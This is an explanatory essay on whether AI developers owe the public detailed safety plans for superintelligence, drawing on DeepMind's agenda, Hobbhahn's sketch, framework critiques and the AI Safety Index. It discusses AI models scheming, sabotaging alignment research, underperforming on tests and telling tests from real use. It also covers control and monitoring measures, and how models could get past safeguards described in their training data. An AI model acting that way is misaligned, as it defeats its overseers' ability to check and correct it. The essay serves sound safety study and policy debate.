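# Detailed safety plans for superintelligence, the charge of false precision, and adaptive planning as an alternative

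## What counts as a safety plan, and why its level of detail is disputed

A safety plan for superintelligence is a written account of how people intend to develop AI far more capable than themselves without losing control of it. Several companies are openly trying to build such AI, and critics ask them for a plan, preferably a detailed one. Some AI safety researchers answer that nobody knows enough to write a detailed plan, and that any attempt would present guesses as knowledge. Others would rather have planners state in advance what they will watch for and how they will respond. The disagreement is partly factual, but much of it comes from people using the word "plan" for different things.

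Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The essay *The Problem*, which argues that such AI would put humanity's survival in extreme danger, uses a slightly stricter definition, AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. Much of what companies publish about safety deals with less capable systems. Anthropic, for instance, wrote in the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap that its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. That would be an enormous change, but AI that only matches such teams would not yet be superintelligence.

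Developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Many other firms build products on these models, but the developers decide what to train next and when to stop, so they face most of the demand for a safety plan.

Most of them have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards ("frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most frameworks cover AI that helps with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and AI that acts on its own. They are largely voluntary, though a few governments have begun to write parts of them into law.

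### Five things people call a plan

The least detailed kind of safety plan is just a goal. Safe Superintelligence says on its website that safe superintelligence is its mission, its name and its "entire product roadmap". The company plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. A reader can learn the company's aim from this but couldn't use it to judge, a year later, whether the company was on course.

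A research agenda lists open problems and approaches that seem worth trying. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) does this for Google DeepMind in more than a hundred pages. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what skilled people do.) The paper sets out two lines of defence against misalignment, meaning AI that knowingly acts against its developer's intent. The developer first tries to train a model that pursues the intended goals, for example by having copies of the AI point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. In case that fails, the developer also treats the model as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring what it does. Shah and colleagues call the paper a "research agenda" and "a roadmap rather than a solution" because many of the problems in it remain open.

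A roadmap in the narrower sense consists of milestones with dates. Anthropic publishes one. It aims to have a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement by January 1, 2027, and to finish a broad hardening of its security by July 1, 2027. It also reports what happened to earlier goals. It finished one on automated red-teaming (attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses) early, moved a security target from May to September 2026, and in October retired an alignment goal "in its current form" while it considers which goals work best. Outsiders can use such a document to check whether the company meets its milestones on time. The milestones are worthwhile, but a company can reach every one of them without knowing whether together they are enough to ensure safety.

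In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to take a specific safety measure if a model reaches a specific capability. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that can meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If tests find this ability, the developer will strengthen security, control who can use the model and how, and monitor use in real time. Bengio and colleagues also describe a stricter commitment in OpenAI's framework, under which the company halts further development at the "Critical" level until its safeguards meet a specified standard. A developer can make such commitments without predicting when or whether a capability will arrive, but it needs a test that can detect the capability.

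A detailed plan in the strict sense sets out the full sequence of steps to an end state, along with the methods, conditions and people responsible for each step. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040*, a scenario also called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the steps. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit. In the early 2030s they together raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI on the level of the best human minds, keep it in guarded data centres and use it to work on aligning something smarter. Around 2040, once they are very certain that the AI is aligned, they give it the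 final say over such things as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence comes after that.

When people mix these up, they end up arguing about different things. Max Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety. In July 2026, none got more than a D+ for "existential safety", according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that companies pursuing superintelligence lack a plan for managing it safely. A Google DeepMind employee could fairly reply that the company has published a hundred pages on safety. Both would be right, because Tegmark is asking about superintelligence, while the employee is pointing to a research agenda that leaves "novel risks from superintelligence" to future work. In that agenda, Shah and colleagues use AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults as their reference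 point.

Researchers who decline to write a plan can also misunderstand the request. In 2022 OpenAI published its approach to alignment research, which was to use AI that is not yet well aligned to help align AI. Rob Bensinger then passed on a challenge from his colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing writers on the dangers of AI. They disagreed with OpenAI's approach but strongly supported its decision to publish it, and they asked Anthropic and DeepMind to come up with a plan too, "possibly a branching one". A branching plan does not require anyone to foresee a single path through the next decade, so a researcher who objects that nobody can do so has not answered their request.

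### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

How detailed a plan should be depends on what kind of ignorance the planner faces. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where nobody can calculate them. A casino faces risk because it knows what share of spins it will win in the long run, even though it cannot predict where the ball will land. Under ordinary uncertainty, people still understand roughly how things work and what might happen, so they can estimate. For example, a shipping company that does not know next year's fuel price can work out its costs for a low, a middling and a high price.

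Deep uncertainty is worse. Kwakkel's *Managing deep uncertainty* gives the standard definition, in which the people making or affected by a choice "do not know or cannot agree on" three things: the workings of the system, the odds of each possible future, and the importance of each outcome. Analysts at RAND, an American research institute, use nearly the same words. Because of the "or", a decision-maker can face deep uncertainty even when every expert feels sure, if they are sure of different things.

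Planners overlooked this when they forecast passenger numbers for the Channel Tunnel. Most studies left out low-cost airlines and the price cuts that ferry operators would make in response to the tunnel. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than forecast. More exact data on ferry passengers would probably not have helped much, because the models did not account for this competition.

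Advanced AI seems to fit the definition on all three counts. On how the system works, Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities will not make large sudden jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. But one reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to find a learning algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, in which case controlling giant data centres would not be enough. On likelihood, *The Problem* quotes two estimates from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. As advice to governments, he would put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years at 10%, but he said in April 2024 that he "actually" thinks the existential threat is above 50%. Only the lower figure is limited to a set period, which may explain some of the gap.

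People also disagree about the outcomes. According to Astral Codex Ten, each year of delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe but also leaves people exposed for longer to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that good AI might remove. How to weigh the extra research time against the longer exposure is partly a matter of values. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, conclude that anyone trying to govern AI has to cope with deep uncertainty, since neither engineers nor officials can reliably predict what the systems will be able to do.

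Not everything about AI is deeply uncertain. A developer can decide how to secure its data centres without a theory of superintelligence. Uncertainty grows the further ahead a plan looks, so Shah and colleagues plan for capabilities that could plausibly arise over the "next several scales" of AI development and defer the rest. A critic can accept this approach and still ask who is thinking about the capabilities that come later.

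### Precision and accuracy

False precision means stating something more exactly than the evidence supports, so that it looks better known than it is. Precision is how narrow a statement is, while accuracy is how close it comes to the truth.

Suppose a developer asks five experts how likely a safety technique is to fail on its next model, and they answer 10%, 25%, 37%, 55% and 60%. One employee averages the answers and reports 37.4%. Another reports "between 10% and 60%". The average is calculated correctly, but it would have been 36.4% if the fourth expert had said 50% instead of 55%, a small difference on such a question. The developer therefore learns nothing from the digit after the decimal point. If techniques of this kind in fact fail 20% of the time, the average is more than 17 points too high, while the range includes the correct figure.

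A vague estimate can be too wide to guide a decision, though. A board that would call off training at any chance of failure above 5% can act on the range, because every number in it is higher than that. If the board's limit is 30%, the range doesn't help, because it includes numbers on both sides of the limit. That board may be tempted by a figure like 37.4%, because it seems to settle a question on which the experts are split.

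Plans can have the same fault. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasters behind Plan A estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. In their scenario, every citizen's dividend also rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", which answers part of the objection, but a recommendation still rests on predictions about what would happen if people followed it. Some of the numbers also matter more than others. The missing 1.5% of chips matters a lot because a government could use them to train a dangerous AI in secret. The forecasters estimate that this would take somewhat over a decade, which limits how long the deal can safely last. The date of 2040 matters much less. Astral Codex Ten attributes the quick move to superintelligence in that year to "narrative flow"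 and favors waiting until 2100 if the work takes that long.

Detail is also different from precision. A hospital's evacuation plan can contain forty pages of specific instructions for staff and almost no forecasts. It doesn't have to predict when a fire will break out, or whether one will.

### The three positions and the facts that divide them

Some safety researchers, including Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, think a detailed plan would be misleading now because nobody knows enough to set out a long sequence of steps. They think developers should work on the problems they can foresee and revise their plans as evidence comes in. Critics of the developers want details now, because a company that chooses to build something so dangerous should show how it intends to avoid disaster, and outsiders can't check a vague intention. A third view is that planners should write an adaptive plan instead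 of setting out a single path. Such a plan specifies what people will do now, what they will monitor, and how they will respond if conditions change.

Research on deep uncertainty supports more than one of these views. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) recommends a different way of planning, which uses many models instead of one and looks for strategies that hold up across many futures. He also argues that methods built on prediction "can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions", which sounds like the case against detail. Kolt and colleagues want AI regulation that changes as information comes in, and they observe that the main existing rules do not specify what information would prompt a change. They do not think this is necessarily a defect, since rules that try to cover every contingency also have limits. So even people who favour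 adaptive plans can disagree about how exactly to specify the conditions for changing them.

Who is right depends partly on two factual questions: whether detail misleads readers, and whether publishing a plan makes it harder to change course. If readers find a story more believable because it is richly told, a detailed plan could do harm even when every page is hedged. Much of this objection no longer applies if readers take the hedges seriously. On the second question, Anthropic has moved and dropped published goals without apparent difficulty, but it had announced beforehand that they were subject to change, and moving a deadline is a much smaller change than abandoning a strategy.

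Adaptive plans depend above all on whether warning comes in time. Shah and colleagues expect gradual progress to let developers test their methods as they go. They also think it plausible that AI will speed up AI research, which would leave "very little calendar time in which to notice and react". Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability. Kolt and colleagues use pandemics to illustrate a further difficulty, since closing a border works best early, when officials know least. If a plan requires solid evidence before responding, the response may come too late to be useful.

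The critics' demand is out of date if developers' documents already explain how they would handle superintelligence, but it still applies if those documents cover only the next few generations of models. Developers also have to keep their commitments when doing so hurts their interests. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments that found they were unevenly fulfilled, and note that outside checks on the frameworks remain limited. If developers drop their conditions under pressure, that would count against both adaptive and detailed plans, and it would give the public little reason to be content with no plan at all.

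## The case that a detailed plan would claim knowledge nobody has

Rohin Shah leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team and is first author on the company's hundred-page research agenda. He thinks nobody can honestly claim to have a plan for superintelligence. He made the case at length on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The host, Rob Wiblin, recorded the interview in December 2025 and released it in June 2026. Shah stressed that the opinions were his own and not Google's.

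### From unknown problems to a short horizon

Researchers know some of the problems superintelligence would bring, such as how to check the work of a system that reasons better than its checkers, but they almost certainly haven't found them all. Shah told 80,000 Hours that it would be "sheer hubris" to think anyone had foreseen every problem and solved it, or even had a plan for solving it.

Shah's example comes from anthropics, the study of what observers can infer from the fact that they exist. Two ideally rational people with the same evidence should normally reach the same beliefs, but in anthropics the right belief can depend on who is asking. An AI might then be right to believe something that a human should not, even if the two had the same goals, and people would have to decide whether to let it research such questions for them. Shah doesn't think this matters today, but he thinks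 it might come up before superintelligence arrives. He would rather deal with such problems as they appear than claim to have listed them all.

Shah proposes a cycle instead. His team forecasts, mostly informally, which problems the coming models could raise and prepares for them. If it isn't ready in time, the company might slow down, pause development or talk to governments. Then the team looks ahead again. The planning horizon varies with the problem but is usually between three months and five years. When Wiblin suggested that this meant thinking hard about the next model and hoping the future would take care of itself, Shah objected that five years covers many models. For example, developers currently look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Shah guessed that this would stay useful for another four years or so, and his team was already thinking about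 what to do afterwards.

Planning further ahead also has drawbacks. Shah and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which developers can't wait for conclusive evidence of a danger that could devastate humanity, but safeguards designed early rest on thin evidence and may prove unworkable or unnecessary. The paper therefore defers the more distant risks, because safeguards are much easier to design once researchers can see how the relevant capabilities arise.

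Suppose a plan has ten steps, each of which depends on the one before and has an 80% chance of still making sense when its turn comes. If those chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that the first two steps both hold up, a 41% chance that the first four do, and only an 11% chance that all ten do. Someone who wrote out all ten in equal detail would have put much of the effort into steps that nobody is likely to follow. Readers also couldn't tell from the text that the second step is far more likely to hold up than the tenth.

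### Progress that is gradual in inputs but not in time

Dealing with problems as they arise is safe only if people can notice them before they do serious harm. Shah and colleagues therefore rely on approximate continuity, the assumption that capabilities will not jump while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They do not assume that progress will be gradual over calendar time.

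Suppose a model's general ability rises by one point whenever a developer's inputs grow tenfold. If inputs grow tenfold each year, a developer that tests its models monthly will see about a twelfth of a point of progress between tests. If AI then takes over much of the research and inputs grow tenfold each month, the developer will see a full point of progress between tests. The assumption still holds, because ability depends on inputs exactly as before. But to see progress in steps as small as before, the developer would have to test every time its inputs grew by 21%, or about every two and a half days.

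Shah and colleagues' assumption allows for a sudden gain in capability if the model doesn't go from useless to reliable in one step, if such gains are rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, and if the gain is confined to a narrow skill. A model that suddenly excels at one thing will probably still be held back by its other weaknesses on a complicated real-world task.

Shah and colleagues draw their evidence largely from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. One study they cite predicted overall scores to within 20 percentage points when computing power grew tenfold. Another predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within one point from models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. Scores on individual tasks jump more often, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct, and the two they describe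 involved roughly a tenfold increase in computing power or more.

This is decent evidence that capabilities don't usually increase suddenly, though a 20-point error can be the difference between a model that mostly fails and one that mostly succeeds. Shah and colleagues also point out that outsiders might find a way to make a model already on the market much more capable, giving its users abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

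A larger gap is that the assumption covers only what models can do. In the interview, Shah said that a model's tendency to behave badly could change a lot between versions, because small changes late in training can have big effects on it. Safety methods could also stop working even if capabilities keep rising smoothly. The researcher behind Resolution, a new nonprofit, told Reed (2026) that he expects a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. Human checking is an obvious candidate, since people may be able to judge a model's work until the model becomes slightly better than they are, and then quickly lose that ability.

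Calendar time is a problem for Shah's method too, because he gives his horizon in months and years, and in the example above, five years of progress takes five months once AI does the research. He expects safety research to keep up, because most of it resembles the research that makes models more capable, and the same AI systems could do both. He is less hopeful about governance, which takes different skills and which governments may not want to hand to AI. But he would also fall back on governance if his team were unprepared. Faster progress therefore makes a developer more likely to need help from governments, while leaving them less time to provide it.

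In December 2025, Shah thought it might take roughly a decade for AI to match human AI researchers. Others think it could happen much sooner, including Anthropic, which treats early 2027 as plausible in its roadmap. According to 80,000 Hours, Paul Christiano, who co-invented training AI on human feedback, argued in his 2026 Hinton Lectures that capabilities will probably grow much faster in 2027 and 2028 as AI automates AI research. If he is right, a five-year plan written today may have to cover most of what Shah hoped to leave for later.

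### Advice that reversed, and projects without roadmaps

Shah's best evidence that details go out of date is a change in his field's advice about training data. Two or three years before the interview, many safety researchers wanted developers to train models on more writing about AI alignment, so that the models could later help with alignment research. By late 2025, Shah said, opinion had almost completely reversed, and researchers wanted to filter such writing out. They worried that a model could learn from it how to play a malicious AI, and that a misaligned model would more easily get past safeguards it had read about in detail. A company that had committed to the old advice would now be making its models less safe.

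Shah uses this mainly as an argument against binding commitments, which he thinks companies would drop anyway. It is a weaker argument against plans, since people can revise them. Writing down the reason for a step can even help people notice when to drop it. For example, if a developer had written that it was adding alignment research to its training data because models learn from what they read, a colleague might well have asked what else models would learn from that research.

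Shah also denies that big projects normally start from a detailed roadmap. In an online discussion, a critic told him that any large, important project should have a sketch of the future that people can fill in and check for consistency. Shah replied that this matched his experience of projects of up to about ten person-years of research, but not of large and complex ones. He added that startups, which also attempt something new, don't usually get this advice. The critic offered to bet at ten to one that the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project each had a high-level roadmap early on, meaning a list of the core technical problems and some plausible solutions to try. The critic admitted to not having checked. Shah answered that Google DeepMind's research agenda was already a plan by that standard.

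Neither the critic nor Shah offered historical evidence, and it might not have resolved much of their disagreement. Early leaders of the Manhattan Project could have listed the main obstacles to a bomb without knowing which method of producing fissile material would work. The critic was asking for that kind of list, whereas Shah was mostly rejecting something closer to a schedule. Whether the agenda's list covers the right problems remains in dispute, since it sets aside those that only superintelligence would bring.

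Christiano took a similar view in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written that any world that was going to survive AI would by now have a written, public plan for doing so. Christiano doubted that surviving worlds have that kind of plan, and thought Yudkowsky had no clear picture of what successful plans look like in practice. But he also wrote that if the problem turns out to be severe and arrives quickly, "it would be better if we had a clearer plan further in advance". People would still have to adapt the plan, he thought, but they would be much better off starting from one that looked workable on paper.

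Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a related distinction in 2023 between a plan and a playbook. He associated a plan with efforts, such as starting a company, that will almost certainly fail unless people achieve several specific things. A playbook is a set of measures that each help somewhat, even if people neglect the others. His playbook included alignment research, standards for AI developers and better information security. People can try many such measures at once and put more effort into the ones that work.

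Karnofsky preferred the playbook because he thought humanity had a real, though not good enough, chance of avoiding disaster even without much extra effort. Shah similarly considers catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to spend his career on, but hasn't seen a convincing argument that it happens by default. Both rely heavily on their doubt that disaster is the default. If it is, and people can prevent it only by getting several things right together, a playbook doesn't ensure that anyone will do all of them. So someone could agree with Shah about how little anyone can foresee and still want a plan because they think the danger is greater.

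### What the argument depends on

If nobody knows what problems superintelligence will bring, that is at least as good a reason not to build it as to proceed step by step, as Shah proposes. His argument also depends on developers noticing each problem early enough to fix it. The Wright brothers didn't need to foresee every difficulty of flight, because a bad glider failed visibly and they could build another. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano gives a reason to doubt that AI developers will have the same advantage. He notes that people usually solve technical problems by fixing failures, but that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing may force them to solve it until it is too late.

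Shah replies that researchers can study many of the underlying difficulties in advance, such as how to oversee a more capable system, though he grants that their methods must still work once AI is able to take over. He also says that success with today's models is weak evidence about future ones, because today's models lack the capabilities he was worried about. This limits how much developers can learn by fixing problems as they arise. They will get better at handling the problems they have already met, but later ones may be different.

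Even if Shah is right that problems will appear in time, that doesn't mean developers should leave what they already foresee unwritten. His own paper shows how much they can write without pretending to know the future. In it, Shah and colleagues describe what would undermine their approach. If progress with current methods stalls, much of their research will matter less, but so will the danger. If a different kind of AI replaces the current one, many of their plans will no longer fit, and they will have to rethink the approach from scratch. They also set aside "goal drift", in which an AI's goals change as it reasons and learns after training, but say researchers should keep monitoring how well AI learns new things on the fly, so they notice when this risk becomes plausible.

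They even discuss superintelligence, expecting that by the time anyone could build it, AI will do most of the safety research, with each generation of aligned models helping to align the next. This works only if the earlier models are aligned. A misaligned model that was merely contained could sabotage the research, and people might struggle to catch it because new research is hard to verify. The passage is short and conditional, which is hardly hubris. A longer version could specify how much evidence of alignment a developer would need before trusting a model with this work.

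Some of what critics want requires no forecast. Shah says his company would possibly slow down or pause if it were unprepared, but he offers no test for being unprepared. He told 80,000 Hours that his team's role is advisory, and that if Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, disagrees with a recommendation, Pichai's decision prevails. Google could write down what evidence would lead it to pause, and who would decide, without knowing anything about the exotic problems of superintelligence.

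Shah would probably object that a rule written before the evidence comes in is too crude to follow. He would rather have outside auditors who have good access to the company, know the details, and can use their judgment. This is a reasonable case against letting a rule replace judgment, but auditors also need to know what the company meant to do. Otherwise, they can't tell whether it has changed its plans for a good reason.

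### When uncertainty becomes an excuse

In 2023, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, described the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the mistake of reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He asked readers to imagine astronomers spotting an enormous alien starship on its way to Earth. Having no idea what the ship was going to do would not reassure anyone.

Some arguments against planning for superintelligence rest on the mistaken idea that if planning is impossible, the lack of a plan is no reason for concern. A company makes this mistake if it says that superintelligence is too unpredictable to plan for and then carries on building it without concern. Superintelligence may be that unpredictable, but this doesn't justify the company's lack of concern.

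Shah, by contrast, doesn't treat ignorance as a sign of safety. Shah and colleagues write that the less predictable progress is, the wider the safety margins must be, and that if progress were extremely unpredictable, adequate protection would become impractical. Shah described one such margin in the interview. Google DeepMind sets its tests for dangerous capabilities to raise the alarm well before it thinks a model would be dangerous, in case the next model is somewhat more capable than expected. He is also willing to stop scaling up AI. In December 2025 he thought the next step was still safe, but he accepted that at some point a further step might not be.

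Shah's position could still lead to the fallacy in practice. A team will sometimes be unable to tell whether it is prepared, and a company with a launch date will be tempted to go ahead unless someone shows that the team is unprepared. Uncertainty would then favour building. To prevent this, the company would have to commit beforehand to waiting when the evidence is unclear, and Shah does not say whether his method requires this.

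## The case that developers owe the public a detailed plan

People who want a detailed plan mostly accept that nobody can foresee everything superintelligence will bring, but they think this uncertainty gives the companies building it more to explain. They argue that a company that exposes everyone to a danger it can't fully describe should at least write down what it expects, what it will do and how much risk it will accept, so that others can object while there is still time.

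### What Hobbhahn asked for

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, made this case in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025). He thought AI could plausibly replace a top researcher at a leading developer by 2027, and that a plan was needed even if readers only gave this a chance of more than 10%. He argued that models were becoming so capable that "acting without a clear plan is irresponsible".

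Hobbhahn imagined a developer that is convinced it will build AGI by 2027 and is willing to follow his plan, but won't accept a delay of more than three months. He set two minimum conditions. The developer must secure its model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run the model. It must also make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up research isn't successfully scheming, which means secretly working against its developer. The developer would use that AI to make the next one safe, so sabotage could leave later AIs unsafe too.

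The rest of Hobbhahn's sketch depends on whether models keep reasoning in text that people can read and that reflects the real reasons for their actions. If they do, the developer should rely mainly on monitoring that reasoning and the model's actions. If they don't, it should rely mainly on control, which means assuming the model is scheming and arranging its work so that it can't do serious harm anyway. In both cases, the other method is the backup. Hobbhahn thought readable reasoning was worth paying roughly twice as much for in normal use, and up to five times as much when the stakes are high. His sketch covers both cases without predicting which will arise, so it is a small example of the branching plan that Yudkowsky and Soares had asked for.

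Hobbhahn called the post low-effort and considered his suggestions far from sufficient. He wrote that a better plan would state where the risk comes from, how much risk the developer expects, the size of its safety budget and what risks it is willing to take. Readers could then ask which measures the budget would pay for and how much each would reduce the risk. He expected this to be hard to quantify but thought even rough guesses would help.

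He also wanted evidence on whether different safeguards fail together. Suppose a developer has two monitors, each of which misses 10% of a model's attempts at sabotage. If their misses are independent, 1% of attempts get past both, but if both miss the same attempts, 10% do and the second monitor adds nothing. Readers can't tell which is true from a plan that only lists the two monitors.

Hobbhahn wanted developers to publish their plans, apart from secret information, so that governments, academics and civil society could criticise and improve them. He thought company leaders should tell employees how much risk they are implicitly willing to take, and that outside experts should see the plan too, under confidentiality agreements if necessary. He gave a moral reason for informing the public, arguing that if a company says its technology will affect nearly everyone, those people should be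 able to understand why they should or shouldn't expect it to be safe.

Shah's example of training data illustrates a risk of publishing: a misaligned model may get past safeguards more easily if its training data describes them. But a company could explain to outside experts how its monitors work, and tell the public only what the monitors have to achieve and how often they achieve it.

Hobbhahn's own post drew useful criticism. One reader pointed out that he had assumed governments wouldn't react in time, and so had left out work that might get them to react, such as demonstrating dangerous capabilities to officials. The reader also asked what the trailing companies should do if one developer pulled far ahead, which Hobbhahn's sketch didn't address.

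### Consistency and the two historical projects

The critic who debated Shah online wanted detail partly because people can check a detailed plan for consistency. Hobbhahn found an inconsistency in his own sketch. His plan assumed that a company would refuse to pause for more than three months but would pay extra for readable reasoning, and a company that refuses the longer pause might also refuse to pay. Each assumption is plausible alone, and the conflict is easy to miss until someone writes both down.

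The critic was probably right to bet that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had roadmaps. In May 1942, before the US Army took over the bomb project, its scientific leaders recommended pursuing five ways of producing fissile material at once, including three methods of separating uranium and two types of reactor for making plutonium. NASA engineers were already studying how to land people on the Moon when President Kennedy set the goal in May 1961, and they compared several routes before the agency chose one in July 1962.

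Both roadmaps also changed a great deal. The bomb project soon dropped one of its methods for separating uranium, and in 1944 it had to abandon its first design for a plutonium bomb and reorganise its laboratory around another. This is better evidence for listing several options than for fixing a sequence of steps. Two famous successes are also a biased sample, since projects that failed may have had roadmaps too. The Manhattan Project kept its plans secret, so its success isn't evidence that developers should publish theirs.

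Regardless of the history, the critic also wanted Google DeepMind to say plainly, both inside the company and in public, if it had no plan for misaligned superintelligence. The critic allowed that there might be good arguments for not having one. But once the company admitted it, its leaders could try to fix the problem or use the admission to help slow the race between companies.

This would take little effort and require no forecast. Shah has more or less said it, but as a personal opinion on a podcast, where investors and officials could easily miss it. His colleagues came close to saying it in 2024 when, according to the Future of Life Institute, they wrote that their research bets "do not necessarily add up to a systematic way of addressing risk".

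### The charge of false precision turned around

Shah's side warns that a detailed plan would claim knowledge nobody has. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), make a similar criticism of documents with too little detail. Their paper is in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, though the series doesn't represent the views of the whole institute.

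Collman and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dating from December 2023 to March 2025. Each company chose certain dangers to test for. A company that goes ahead once it has dealt with those dangers is assuming that the risk from everything it left out is small enough to ignore. That is a strong claim about the unknown, and the reviewers found no adequate argument for it in any of the five frameworks.

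Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because nobody understood the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that an estimate, supported by evidence, that the risk lies below some stated level would justify leaving it out, but a lack of understanding does not.

They also object to wording that slightly overstates what a company knows. Anthropic called a set of safeguards "appropriate for all of our current models" when it could only say that it believed so. Google DeepMind described what it would do with models that pose severe risks, when it could only mean models it had assessed as posing them. The difference matters because a test shows only the least a model can do. Users may later find ways to make the model do more, and a capable model might deliberately underperform on the test.

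Collman and colleagues want developers to "put a number on your uncertainty, even if that number is itself a guess". A developer would estimate the chances of overlooking a dangerous capability, missing one in testing or lacking adequate safeguards, and then estimate how much risk remains.

Suppose a developer estimates a 20% chance that its next model will have a dangerous capability it tests for. The tests miss such a capability one time in ten, and when they catch it, the safeguards fail one time in ten. That leaves a 3.8% chance that the model has the capability without working safeguards. The developer also guesses at a 3% chance of some equally serious danger that nobody thought to test for. If the two risks are independent, the total risk is about 6.7%, and a framework that covers only the tested capability leaves out nearly half of it.

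The 3% is little more than a hunch. If the true figure could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, the total could be from about 5% to 13%. Publishing that range wouldn't be false precision, because it reflects how little the developer knows. It would also show readers that much of the uncertainty comes from dangers nobody has tested for, and that they should press the company about those dangers.

Numbers can still mislead. Collman and colleagues cite NASA as an organisation that publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure. But when the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, he found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. In total, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, including Challenger. The managers' figure was far too low, but Feynman could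 compare it with the engineers' figure and show how far apart they were, which would have been harder if the managers had given only a general assurance that the shuttle was safe.

Collman and colleagues don't expect developers to volunteer such risk estimates. They think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding, and that an honest estimate would scare off investors and lead policymakers to ask whether these companies should exist. A company that thinks the risk is much lower could publish and defend its own estimate, which critics would then dispute, as Collman and colleagues want.

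### Grading the developers

No major developer had published such an estimate by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July, covers nine companies and lists no public plan from any of them that quantifies the risk of losing control. For "existential safety", Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+ and Google DeepMind a D. Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades had changed little since the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which gave the top three a D each and failed the other five companies.

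The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies returned. Seven outside experts did the grading:

- David Krueger, University of Montreal
- Sharon Li, University of Wisconsin-Madison
- Tegan Maharaj, HEC Montréal
- Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth advocacy group Encode
- Stuart Russell, University of California, Berkeley
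- Robert Trager, University of Oxford
- Yi Zeng, Renmin University of China

The experts graded only areas they knew well and decided for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute then averaged their grades.

Besides a company's plans, the grade for existential safety reflects how it monitors AI used internally, what safety research it publishes and how it supports outside researchers. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three companies, which scored higher than the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

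Ideally, a company's strategy would be a detailed agenda that is "highly likely to solve the core alignment and control problems" very soon. Shah thinks nobody can honestly offer that for superintelligence, so a low grade for strategy partly reflects the state of the science. A company could put other items on the list in place today, including clear criteria for halting development, procedures for responding to serious signs of misalignment, and protections against insiders who might use a superintelligent system to seize political power.

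The institute isn't a neutral observer. Elsewhere in the index, it looks at whether companies have endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Its staff also prepared the graders' evidence sheets and had already written "No explicit strategy found" on those for the top three companies. The panel's verdict is therefore weaker evidence than seven separate searches would have been. However, the companies could submit evidence through the survey, and the top three all returned it.

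Z.ai replied that it had an internal strategy but hadn't published one. Under the Future of Life Institute's method, a company with an excellent secret plan can score as badly as a company with no plan. This is a flaw if the aim is to measure how safe companies are, but it makes sense if companies owe the public an explanation. Krueger clearly thinks they do. In a statement published by the institute, he called their lack of progress towards credible plans "scandalous".

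### Plan A

The most detailed published plan comes from outside the developers. The AI Futures Project released Plan A on July 9, 2026. The plan is 90 pages long, according to Timewell (2026). More than a dozen supplements cover subjects such as verification, economics and secret AI projects. The team was still logging corrections in late September.

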